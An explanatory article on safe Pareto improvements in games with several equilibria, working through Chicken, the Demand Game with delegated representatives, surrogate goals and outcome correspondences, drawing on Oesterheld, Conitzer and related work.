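# Safe Pareto improvements in games with several equilibria

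## Why can a game have several reasonable outcomes?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people each make a choice and the result depends on all their choices. Many games have more than one outcome that sensible players could reach, and game theorists have no agreed method for predicting which one it will be. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way around this long-standing difficulty. A safe Pareto improvement is a change from one game to another that leaves no player worse off, whatever the players would have done in the old game, given a few assumptions about how their play in the old game relates to their play in the new one.

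### Reading a payoff table

Two countries both want a stretch of desert where geologists have found oil. Each can send its army to annex the desert (Demand) or give up the claim and use its army only to guard its own borders (Refrain). If both demand, they fight a devastating war. Oesterheld and Conitzer attach these numbers to the four possibilities, as part of a larger game:

| | Player 2 demands | Player 2 refrains |
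|---|---|---|
| Player 1 demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1 refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The rows are Player 1's actions and the columns are Player 2's. An outcome is one action for each player and the resulting payoffs. Each cell lists Player 1's payoff first, so if Player 1 demands and Player 2 refrains, Player 1 gets 2 and Player 2 gets 0. The players choose at the same time. Game theorists call a game with this pattern Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

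Payoffs stand for the players' preferences, which need not be about money. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, gives the example of a television game show in which two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly pick "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000; if only one steals, that player gets $100,000 and the other nothing; if both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah cares only about her own winnings, she should steal, since stealing never earns her less. But if she likes the even split best, and would rather Steven went home with something than nobody did, she should split. A table of dollar amounts therefore defines a game only once its entries are replaced by how each player ranks the outcomes, including any concern for fairness or for the other player.

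The sizes of the payoffs matter too, because players sometimes have to weigh gambles. If a country values war at −3, yielding at 0 and winning the desert at 2, it is indifferent between yielding for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 probability of winning the desert and a 0.4 probability of war, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

### Discarding bad actions

Some games have only one reasonable outcome. An action is strictly dominated if another single action gives its player a higher payoff whatever the others do, and a rational player has no reason to take it. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) uses payoffs of 2 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so cooperating is strictly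 dominated. Both players therefore defect and get 1, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

Removing one action can expose another. In this game from Apt, Player 1 picks a row and Player 2 a column:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Centre | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Top strictly dominates Bottom, and Middle strictly dominates Right. Centre is not strictly dominated at first because it ties with Top in the Right column. Once Right is eliminated, Top gives Player 1 a higher payoff than Centre in both remaining columns, so Centre is eliminated too. Only the Top row is left, where Middle gives Player 2 a higher payoff than Left. The players end at Top and Middle, with payoffs of 2 and 1.

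Each round requires a further assumption about what the players know about each other. Player 1 can drop Centre only if confident that Player 2 is rational and so will not choose Right. Player 2 can then drop Left only if confident that Player 1 has followed this reasoning and dropped Centre.

The reduced game is what remains after players remove strictly dominated actions until none are left. In a finite game, the order of removal does not affect which game remains, a result that Apt credits to two independent papers from 1990. The order can matter if players also remove weakly dominated actions, which do worse than another action in some cells and tie with it in the rest.

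In Chicken, Demand is better against a player who refrains (2 instead of 1), and Refrain is better against a player who demands (0 instead of −3). Neither action dominates the other, so this procedure removes nothing and the reduced game is Chicken itself.

### The three equilibria of Chicken

When dominance does not determine an outcome, game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy can be pure, meaning a single action, or mixed, meaning a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities.

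The Chicken table has two pure equilibria, and in each of them one player demands while the other refrains. If Player 1 demands and Player 2 refrains, Player 1 would fall from 2 to 1 by switching, and Player 2 would fall from 0 to −3. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. The other two cells are not equilibria. If both demand, either player could switch to Refrain and get 0 instead of −3. If both refrain, either could switch to Demand and get 2 instead of 1.

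There is one more, in mixed strategies. Let q be the probability that Player 2 demands. Player 1 can then expect

- from Demand: −3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 5q
- from Refrain: 0q + 1(1 − q) = 1 − q

Player 1 is willing to randomise only if the two expected payoffs are equal, which happens when 4q = 1, so Player 2 must demand with probability q = 1/4. The payoffs are symmetric, so Player 2 is willing to randomise only if Player 1 also demands with probability 1/4. When both do so, neither can gain by changing, because every strategy gives a player the same expected payoff, 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. War breaks out with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

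The same two lines show that there are no other equilibria. If q is below 1/4, Player 1's only best reply is to demand for certain, and Player 2's best reply to that is to refrain. If q is above 1/4, Player 1 refrains for certain and Player 2 demands. Both cases give a pure equilibrium already listed.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. When such a game has several equilibria, removing strictly dominated actions doesn't narrow them down. A strictly dominated action is never a best reply, so no equilibrium uses one, and removing it leaves the set of equilibria unchanged.

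A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every player at least as well off, and it is strict if some player gains. (Many textbooks use the name only for the strict kind; Oesterheld and Conitzer also allow the case in which nothing changes for anyone.) Every other outcome of Chicken is a strict Pareto improvement on war, but none of the three equilibria is a Pareto improvement on another. Moving from one pure equilibrium to the other takes one player from 2 to 0. Moving from a pure equilibrium to the mixed one takes the player who would have yielded from 0 to 3/4, but leaves the player who would have won worse off. If both players refrained, they would get 1 each, which is more than in the mixed equilibrium, but each would then be tempted to demand.

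### What changes when players move in turn

Now suppose that Player 1 moves first and Player 2 sees the move before replying. Player 2 needs a plan for each of Player 1's possible moves, and one such plan is to demand no matter what. Player 1's best response to that plan is to refrain, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 0 and Player 2 a payoff of 2. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing plans alone.

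But the plan rests on a threat that Player 2 would not want to carry out. If Player 1 did demand, Player 2 would get −3 by carrying out the threat and 0 by refraining, and so would refrain. In 1965, Reinhard Selten proposed ruling out such equilibria. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a plan for a game played in stages that is a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that could be reached, including parts the players never expect to reach.

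We can solve a game this short by working backwards. If Player 1 demands, Player 2 refrains, because 0 is better than −3. If Player 1 refrains, Player 2 demands, because 2 is better than 1. Player 1 foresees both replies and demands, since demanding yields 2 and refraining yields 0. These strategies form the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, which favours whoever moves first.

Subgame perfection does not rule out any of the three Nash equilibria of Chicken with simultaneous moves. The game has no later stage in which a player would have to carry out a threat, so the only subgame to check is the whole game, and all three are already equilibria of it.

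### The same game under other names

The last notion concerns pairs of games. Two games are isomorphic if they become the same once actions are renamed and each player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. In symbols, each player i has a multiplier mᵢ > 0 and a constant bᵢ such that, in matching outcomes,

new payoff = mᵢ × old payoff + bᵢ.

Take Chicken, call Demand "Press" and Refrain "Yield", double Player 1's payoffs and add 4, and multiply Player 2's by 10:

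| | Player 2 presses | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 presses | −2, −30 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 yields | 4, 20 | 6, 10 |

The payoffs look different, but the equilibria are the same. If Player 1 presses and Player 2 yields, switching would lower Player 1's payoff from 8 to 6 and Player 2's from 0 to −30. The outcome where Player 2 presses and Player 1 yields is an equilibrium for the same reason. In the mixed equilibrium, Player 1 is indifferent when 8 − 10q = 6 − 2q, which again gives q = 1/4. Player 2 is indifferent when 20 − 50p = 10 − 10p, where p is the probability that Player 1 presses, so p is also 1/4 and conflict still has probability 1/16.

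A player chooses a best reply by comparing their own payoffs, and multiplying those payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the result. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, also proves a converse. Among rules that rewrite a game's payoffs cell by cell, the only ones that preserve the Nash equilibria of every game multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant, which may vary with what the other players do. Preserving each player's ranking of the outcomes is not enough. For example, replacing −3 with −8 in the original Chicken table preserves every ranking and both pure equilibria, but it changes the mixed equilibrium so that each player demands with probability 1/9.

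Isomorphic games form a narrower class than Tewolde's because the constant added to a player's payoffs must be the same in every cell. This restriction preserves each player's ranking of the outcomes, so it also preserves which outcomes are Pareto improvements on others.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use two conventions for comparing games. They do not let an isomorphism swap the players, since Player 1 is the same person or company in both games. They also measure a player's payoffs in different games on the same scale, so a payoff of 8 in the Press and Yield table is better for Player 1 than a payoff of 2 in the original.

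### Which equilibrium?

Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which equilibrium, if any, the players will play when a game has several. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls this problem "unsolved and probably unsolvable". Some theories pick out a single equilibrium, but none is generally accepted.

The mixed equilibrium in Chicken is the only one that treats both players alike, which is an argument for choosing it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that many games are not symmetric, so this argument cannot serve as a general rule. Even where it applies, both players do worse in the mixed equilibrium than if both refrained. The argument also gives a player who is confident of winning no reason to randomise.

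Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) note in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each player in Chicken may expect the equilibrium they prefer. These expectations need not be foolish, since the payoff table contradicts neither of them, and skill at strategy does not bring them into line. The definition of Nash equilibrium can be used to test a given combination of strategies, but it offers two players who choose separately no way to arrive at the same one.

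Suppose each country believes there is a 10% chance that the other will demand. Demanding then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, while refraining has an expected payoff of only 0.9. Both countries therefore demand and get −3, even though each made the best choice given its beliefs and was aiming for an equilibrium of the game, the one in which it demands and the other refrains.

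## What is a safe Pareto improvement?

The two countries in that example can avoid the war without first agreeing on who should get the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer show how with a larger version of this example, which they call the Demand Game.

### The Demand Game

The countries are Aliceland and Bobbesia. The Chicken table covered only the case in which both of them raise an army. In the full game a country can also do without one. It can send only its leader to claim the desert (Demand unarmed), or it can neither claim the desert nor raise an army (Refrain unarmed). Each country therefore has four actions, with Aliceland's in the rows:

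| | Demand armed | Refrain armed | Demand unarmed | Refrain unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The four cells at the top left are the Chicken game. If only one country has an army, it notices that the other is defenceless and invades, which gives the invader a payoff of 5 and the victim −5. If neither has an army, the payoffs are the same as in Chicken, except that when both leaders claim the desert, they do not fight, so each country gets 1 instead of −3.

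Arming strictly dominates not arming. Against an armed Bobbesia, Aliceland gets at worst −3 with an army and −5 without one. Against an unarmed Bobbesia, it gets 5 with an army and at most 2 without one. The same holds for Bobbesia. Removing the unarmed actions leaves Chicken as the reduced game, with its three equilibria and risk of war. So both countries arm, although every armed outcome has an unarmed counterpart that gives each of them at least as high a payoff.

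### Leaving the choice to representatives

Each parliament appoints a commission to choose its action, led by Alice in Aliceland and by Bob in Bobbesia. Alice and Bob are representatives, meaning people or programs that play on a player's behalf under that player's instructions. Aliceland's parliament could order Alice to demand the desert, but it trusts her judgement more than its own, so it would rather tell her to do whatever she thinks best for the country. If both parliaments do this, Alice and Bob play the Demand Game unchanged. The game that the representatives play if nobody changes anything is called the default game.

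Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the instructions are public and binding, and that Alice and Bob then choose at the same time and cannot make commitments or delegate further. They also assume that the representatives have no private interests, although economists who study delegation usually worry about agents who want something different from their employers. Alice is a better strategist than her parliament, and she pursues exactly the goals that it gives her. Her parliament could align her goals with its own, for example, through a contract that pays her in proportion to the payoff of the final outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer also mention software agents whose goals are written into a contract that anyone can inspect.

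Besides asking its representative to do their best, a parliament can restrict the representative's actions and tell them to value outcomes differently from the way the country does. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the resulting game a subset game. It uses only actions from the original game, but the payoffs may be entirely different.

### Removing the war

The parliaments use both powers. They forbid Alice and Bob to raise an army, and they tell them to value a clash of unarmed demands at −3, as if it were war. Alice and Bob now play this game:

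| | Bob demands unarmed | Bob refrains unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Alice demands unarmed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Alice refrains unarmed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Number for number, this is Chicken again. Alice and Bob face the same strategic problem as before, so whatever reasoning would have led them to an outcome in the armed game should lead them to its unarmed counterpart here. If Alice would have demanded while Bob refrained, she should still demand and he should still refrain. But the −3 for a clash now exists only in the representatives' instructions. The countries really get 1 each:

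| What Alice and Bob do | Countries' payoffs by default (armed) | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions (unarmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country loses in any row, and both gain in the first. If Alice and Bob are as overconfident as the countries were in the earlier example, both will still demand, but this time their mistake won't harm the countries.

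Disarmament alone would not have been a safe Pareto improvement. If the parliaments banned armies but left the payoffs as they really are, demanding would strictly dominate refraining, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0 against a country that demands and 2 instead of 1 against a country that refrains. Both representatives would demand, and each country would get 1 for certain. That is better than war, but it is worse for Aliceland if Alice would otherwise have won the desert, for a payoff of 2. The pretended penalty keeps demanding as risky for the representatives as before, so each country keeps whatever chance it had of winning the desert.

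Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on the other parliament giving a matching one. If Aliceland disarmed regardless, Bobbesia could raise an army and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. The parliaments therefore need a way to commit mutually, such as contracts that refer to each other.

### The definition

Write Γ for the default game and Γˢ for a subset game of it. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the representatives reach if they play Γ, and let u give the payoffs that the original players attach to an outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer call Γˢ a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

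u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality must hold for every player. The improvement is strict if, in addition, there is some player i for whom

uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) > uᵢ(Π(Γ)) with positive probability.

(Both published versions print Γˢ on the two sides of this last inequality, which nothing could satisfy. The right-hand side should have Γ.)

Both sides of each inequality use the original players' payoffs, so the −3 in Alice's instructions is not part of the comparison. The inequalities compare individual outcomes, not averages. Suppose that Alice and Bob would play the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, which gives each country 3/4 on average. A treaty under which both countries always refrain would give each of them 1, but it is not a safe Pareto improvement. With probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, Alice would have demanded while Bob refrained, and Aliceland would have got 2 instead of 1.

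The new instructions in the Demand Game are a strict improvement if war had a positive probability by default. If p is that probability, each country gains 4p on average, because a clash now gives it 1 instead of −3 and nothing else changes. In the mixed equilibrium p is 1/16, so each country's average payoff rises from 3/4 to 1. If Alice and Bob would certainly have avoided war, nobody gains or loses, and the change is still a safe Pareto improvement in the weak sense. The parliaments can therefore adopt the new instructions without knowing p.

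None of this would follow if play in the new game were unrelated to play in the old one. Aliceland's payoff might then drop from 2 to 0 because Alice would have won the armed contest but happens to lose the unarmed one. Oesterheld and Conitzer rule this out with two assumptions. The first is that representatives never play strictly dominated actions, and that removing such actions does not change what they do. The second is that representatives play two reduced games in matching ways if the games are isomorphic. These assumptions determine which outcome of the new game goes with each outcome of the old one, which is called an outcome correspondence. "With certainty" in the definition means certainty given assumptions of this kind.

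The Prisoner's Dilemma has a simpler safe Pareto improvement. By default, both representatives defect and each player gets 1. If the players allow their representatives only to cooperate, each player gets 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this case less interesting because the players know what would have happened by default, so they don't need to reproduce the original game in another form.

### Why insist on certainty?

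Players usually compare risky prospects by their expected payoffs. Aliceland and Bobbesia could therefore work out what each can expect if Alice and Bob play the default game, then agree on an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, that gives both countries more. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that this is unrealistic in a complicated game with many equilibria. The countries delegate because they cannot or will not analyse the game themselves. Even if they tried, the problem of equilibrium selection could leave them unable to assign probabilities to the outcomes. In the terms the economist Frank Knight used in 1921, they face uncertainty, where the odds are unknown, rather than risk, where the odds are known.

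A country can compare two options without knowing the odds. Suppose Aliceland's parliament has several theories about how Alice and Bob make decisions but doesn't know how likely each one is. The parliament should prefer the new instructions if they are at least as good for Aliceland as the old ones under every theory and better under at least one. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe this kind of dominance as the only widely accepted ground for choosing without probabilities.

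The requirement also helps when the countries have definite but conflicting expectations. Suppose Aliceland assigns probability 0.7 to Alice winning the desert, 0.2 to both representatives refraining, and 0.1 to war. It then values the default game at 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. If Bobbesia is equally optimistic about Bob, it also expects 1.3. No lottery over the outcomes of the Demand Game can give both countries that much, because the two payoffs in a cell never add up to more than 2. Yet both will accept the new instructions without having to settle which of them is wrong about Alice and Bob, since each expects the instructions to raise its own payoff from 1.3 to 1.7.

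Requiring certainty means the players must pass up changes that would very probably help them all. For example, the treaty to refrain would fail the definition even if both countries were almost sure war was coming, as long as one of them might have won the desert without the treaty.

### When only one player changes its instructions

In the Demand Game, both countries have to change their instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer also define unilateral safe Pareto improvements, in which only one player changes their representative's actions or payoffs.

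In one example, two players each deploy a robot to work on Project 1 or Project 2. Player 1 prefers Project 1 and Player 2 prefers Project 2, but the robots are more effective if they work on the same one. They also share a resource, which Robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can use the resource as intended or try to steal as much of it as possible, and Robot 2 can guard it closely or allow free access. Stealing is better for Player 1 whatever Robot 2 does, and if Robot 1 steals, guarding is better for Player 2. In the reduced game, the robots therefore choose only between projects, while Robot 1 always steals and Robot 2 always guards. This wastes effort on both sides.

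Player 1 alone can improve on this by forbidding Robot 1 to steal. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource. But the choice of projects might now turn out differently, and Player 2 might fear that Project 1 had become more likely. So Player 1 also tells Robot 1 to value each combination of projects as it would have with theft and guarding: 4 if both robots choose Project 1, 2 if both choose Project 2, and 1 if they choose different projects. Player 2's real payoffs are each one point higher than before. The new choice of projects is thus isomorphic to the old one, and each player does at least as well in each new outcome as in the matching old one.

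### Where the idea came from

The idea of changing preferences to escape a bad outcome goes back at least to the economist Amartya Sen, who discussed it in 1974. *A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations* (Raub, 1990) developed Sen's idea into a game in which players choose their own preferences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player can choose to value defecting against a cooperator at less than the 2 they get from mutual cooperation. That player then wants to cooperate if the other cooperates and defect if the other defects. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium if both players make this change. If only one does, both still defect, so neither player can exploit the other's new preferences.

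Oesterheld and Conitzer see two differences between Raub's work and their own. Raub's players change their preferences to commit themselves to cooperating, while the countries in the Demand Game rely on separate commitments and change their representatives' preferences to preserve the original contest. More importantly, Raub assumes it is known that the players would otherwise defect, whereas safe Pareto improvements are meant for games whose default outcome the players cannot predict.

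The more direct ancestor is the surrogate goal. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a short history by the Center on Long-Term Risk, traces the idea to unpublished work Oesterheld did there in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term and published the first account in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who fears the threat "give me money or I'll kill you". She makes herself care strongly about something otherwise meaningless, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. An extortionist may then threaten to make the sphere instead. She might still pay, but if she doesn't, the result is a harmless piece of metal rather than her death.

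Baumann argued that the new goal should leave threats exactly as attractive to the extortionist as before. If it made them less attractive, he might punish her for adopting it, aiming at her life rather than the sphere. If it made them more attractive, she would lose more money to extortion. The Demand Game has the same structure: a clash between unarmed leaders replaces war, and the representatives dread it just as much. Baumann's essay left open how to choose such a goal and how to convince the other side that the change is real. Baumann thought that people could hardly alter their own goals this way and that artificial agents might find it easier. According to CLR, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, independently proposed a similar idea.

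In their 2021 conference paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer gave the first formal definition of a safe Pareto improvement, proved that the Demand Game has one under their two assumptions, and studied how hard such improvements are to find. They set the payoff for war at −5 instead of −3. With this payoff, demanding with an army only ties with the unarmed actions when the other country also demands with an army. Refraining with an army still strictly dominates both unarmed actions, so the reduced game is again a game of Chicken.

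The full journal article appeared in October 2022. It added the unilateral improvements and the comparison with Sen and Raub. In 2021, the assumption about isomorphic games covered only games with identical payoffs. The article extended it to games whose payoffs differ by multipliers and constants. The robot example depends on this change, because Player 2's payoffs there differ by a constant.

Later papers have varied the definition. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) drops the requirement that the players replace one game with another. It counts any change to the players' strategies that guarantees a Pareto improvement, including a rule that makes programs switch to a better outcome when they are about to reach a wasteful one. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also require that at least one outcome the assumptions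 leave possible become strictly better. The Demand Game meets this condition whatever the probability of war, because the assumptions do not rule war out. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) generalize the definition by imagining an outsider who chooses which of two games Alice and Bob will play and who may rank the outcomes by a standard other than the players' payoffs. They call the chosen game a safe improvement if it is certain to do at least as well as the other by that standard, and a safe Pareto improvement if the standard is that no player loses.

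## Why does it compare two games instead of solving one?

Solving a game means working out how the players will play it, and no accepted method does this for Chicken. But someone who only has to choose between two games may not need to solve either, because knowing how play in one relates to play in the other can be enough.

### One extra unit for everyone

Add 1 to every payoff in the Chicken table:

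| | Player 2 demands | Player 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 demands | −2, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Player 1 refrains | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Suppose a friend of both players can decide which of the two games they play. The new one looks plainly better. But the friend reaches this verdict by comparing each cell with the cell in the same position, which takes for granted that the players would end up in the same position in both games. Without that assumption, any of the four outcomes of Chicken could go with any of the four outcomes of the new game. Here are all 16 pairs, with the outcomes of Chicken in the rows and those of the new game in the columns:

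| | Both demand (−2, −2) | Only 1 demands (3, 1) | Only 2 demands (1, 3) | Both refrain (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand (−3, −3) | no loss | no loss | no loss | no loss |
| Only 1 demands (2, 0) | both lose | no loss | Player 1 loses | no loss |
| Only 2 demands (0, 2) | both lose | Player 2 loses | no loss | no loss |
| Both refrain (1, 1) | both lose | no loss | no loss | no loss |

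In five of the pairs, at least one player does worse. For example, Player 1 might have won the desert in Chicken, for a payoff of 2, but end up at war in the new game, for a payoff of −2.

However, the two games are isomorphic, since the new payoffs are the old ones shifted by a constant. If the players play them alike, only the four pairs on the diagonal remain:

- Both demand: −3, −3 becomes −2, −2.
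- Only Player 1 demands: 2, 0 becomes 3, 1.
- Only Player 2 demands: 0, 2 becomes 1, 3.
- Both refrain: 1, 1 becomes 2, 2.

Each player gains 1 in every case, so the friend can choose the new game without any opinion about which of the four will happen.

The size of the bonus makes no difference to this argument. With a bonus of 0.01, nine of the 16 pairs involve a loss, but the four on the diagonal are still improvements. With a bonus of 5, no pair involves a loss, because the worst payoff in the new game (2) equals the best payoff in Chicken. The friend then needs no assumption about isomorphic games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call an improvement simple if every outcome of the new reduced game is at least as good for every player as every outcome of the old one.

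### Outcome correspondences

Solving a game Γ means finding Π(Γ), the outcome the players would reach. Comparing Γ with another game Γ′ requires only some knowledge of how Π(Γ) and Π(Γ′) are related.

An outcome correspondence is a statement of this knowledge. Let Φ assign to each outcome a of Γ a set Φ(a) of outcomes of Γ′. Oesterheld and Conitzer write Γ ∼Φ Γ′ if

Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

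The correspondence Φ means that if the players would have reached a in Γ, they would reach one of the outcomes in Φ(a) in Γ′. A correspondence is a set of cells in the table of 16 pairs, and if the players play both games the same way, those cells are the diagonal.

Φ(a) may contain several outcomes if we know only roughly what would happen in Γ′. It may also be empty. Since the players must reach some outcome in Γ′, an empty Φ(a) means they would never have reached a in Γ.

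The Demand Game needs these empty sets. In 12 of its 16 outcomes, at least one country is unarmed. Arming strictly dominates not arming, so these 12 map to the empty set. The other four, in which both countries are armed, each map to their unarmed counterpart in the game with the new instructions. That leaves four of the 64 possible pairs of one outcome from each game. If one of the 12 could happen, the improvement might fail, because Aliceland gets 5 when it alone has an army and at most 2 in the new game.

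Oesterheld and Conitzer list five rules for deriving new correspondences from old ones:

- Transitivity: if Γ ∼Φ Γ′ and Γ′ ∼Ψ Γ″, then Γ ∼Ψ∘Φ Γ″. To find the set for an outcome a, take every outcome in Φ(a) and collect everything that Ψ assigns to any of them.
- Intersection: if Γ ∼Φ Γ′ and Γ ∼Ξ Γ′, then Γ ∼Φ∩Ξ Γ′. If the outcome of Γ′ must lie in each of two sets, it must lie in their overlap.
- Symmetry: if Γ ∼Φ Γ′, then Γ′ ∼Φ⁻¹ Γ, where Φ⁻¹ contains the same pairs read backwards.
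- Reflexivity: every game corresponds to itself, with each outcome going to itself alone.
- The empty claim: any two games correspond if Φ assigns every outcome of Γ′ to every outcome of Γ. This is always true and carries no information. (It is empty of content. The sets themselves are as large as possible.)

The Demand Game result uses transitivity to combine two correspondences. The first links the full game to armed Chicken by removing the dominated actions, and the second links armed Chicken to its unarmed copy by renaming the actions. The combined correspondence also holds in reverse, so an unarmed clash under the new instructions implies that the countries would have gone to war by default.

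The intersection rule was missing from the 2022 article, and some proofs depend on it. Suppose we know only that Player 1 would take the same action in Chicken and in the game with the bonus. Eight of the 16 pairs remain, including one with a loss, in which Player 1 alone demands in Chicken but both players demand in the new game. If we instead know only that Player 2 would act the same way in both games, eight pairs again remain, including one with a loss, in which Player 2 alone demands in Chicken but both demand in the new game. Neither fact alone proves that the new game is safe. The intersection rule lets us combine them, which proves it is safe because only the diagonal remains, the four pairs in which both players act the same way in both games.

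### When a correspondence proves an improvement

A correspondence Φ is Pareto-improving if, for every outcome a of the default game, every outcome in Φ(a) is at least as good as a for every player. (This holds automatically when Φ(a) is empty.) In their 2022 article, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a game is a safe Pareto improvement on the default game exactly when there is a Pareto-improving correspondence from the default game to it.

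One direction is immediate. Suppose such a correspondence Φ exists. If the default game would have had outcome a, the new game's outcome lies in Φ(a), and everything in Φ(a) is at least as good for every player as a. So no player is worse off in the new game than in the default game.

Conversely, suppose the new game is a safe Pareto improvement. For each outcome a of the default game, let Φ(a) be the set of all outcomes of the new game that are at least as good as a for every player. This Φ is Pareto-improving by construction. It is also a true correspondence, because if the default game would result in a, then by the definition of a safe Pareto improvement the new game's outcome is certain to be at least as good as a for every player, and so lies in Φ(a).

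For Chicken with the bonus, this construction selects all 11 cells marked "no loss". The new game is therefore a safe Pareto improvement exactly when the players' behaviour is certain to fall in one of those cells. It doesn't have to fall on the diagonal, though we use the diagonal to show that it stays within those cells.

The proof assumes nothing about how people play games, and Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a similar result holds for any two uncertain quantities. Assumptions are needed only to find a correspondence that is true. The theorem covers only weak improvements. Proving that an improvement is strict also requires knowing that an outcome which gets better, such as war in the Demand Game, could have happened.

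In their latest paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld build the two usual assumptions into the definition instead of using correspondences. Under their definition, a new game is a safe Pareto improvement on the old one if it is simple in the sense above, or if its reduced game is isomorphic to the old reduced game and each of its outcomes is at least as good for every player as the matching outcome in the old one. In both cases, some player must also be better off in at least one outcome.

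### Games as unknowns

In 2025, Oesterheld and Conitzer put the idea in a more general form borrowed from constraint satisfaction, a topic in computer science. A typical constraint satisfaction problem is to colour a map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. The regions are variables, the colours are their possible values, and each pair of neighbours has a constraint that rules out some pairs of values.

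In the same way, treat each game as a variable whose value is the outcome it would have if the players played it. An assumption about how two games relate is a constraint between them, that is, an outcome correspondence. An assignment gives every game one outcome, and it is a satisfying assignment if it violates none of the constraints. Write v(X) for the outcome that an assignment v gives to game X, and o′ ⪰ o if the person choosing between the games likes outcome o′ at least as much as o. Then Y is a safe improvement on X if

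v(Y) ⪰ v(X) in every satisfying assignment v.

Y is a strict safe Pareto improvement on X if v(Y) is better than v(X) in every satisfying assignment. This definition is more demanding than the 2022 notion of strictness. Chicken with the bonus meets it, but the disarmed version of the Demand Game does not, because three of its four outcomes leave both countries with the payoffs they would have had anyway.

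The preference ⪰ may leave some outcomes unranked. For instance, the friend of both players might prefer one outcome to another only if neither player objects. An ally of Player 1 would apply a different standard. A version of Chicken that adds 1 to all of Player 1's payoffs and subtracts 1 from all of Player 2's is still isomorphic to the original, and it is a safe improvement for the ally but not for the friend.

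The Demand Game fits this scheme if the available games are all its subset games and ⪰ is based on the payoffs in the original table. There are infinitely many subset games because the parliaments can write any numbers into their instructions. If ⪰ were based on the payoffs in each game's own table instead, the disarmed game would not be an improvement.

The constraints do not have to come from isomorphism, and they do not have to match outcomes one to one. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which two players each choose High or Low. The arrows show how the payoffs change from an old game to a new one:

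| | Player 2: High | Player 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: High | 8, 8 → 9, 8 | 0, 4 → 1, 3 |
| Player 1: Low | 4, 0 → 4, 1 | 7, 7 → 7, 7 |

These games are not isomorphic, but every change in the payoffs makes High more attractive relative to Low. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore argue that a player who would have chosen High in the old game would still choose it in the new one, while a player who would have chosen Low might choose either.

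This constraint alone does not make the new game a safe Pareto improvement. If both players would have chosen Low in the original game, one might switch to High in the new game while the other does not, and both would then get much less than 7. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if we also assume that the players always reach an equilibrium in pure strategies. In each game, that means both choose High or both choose Low. If both would have chosen High, their payoffs go from 8, 8 to 9, 8. If both would have chosen Low, they either stay at 7, 7 or move to 9, 8, so we cannot tell exactly which new outcome goes with the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the added assumption questionable when a game has several equilibria.

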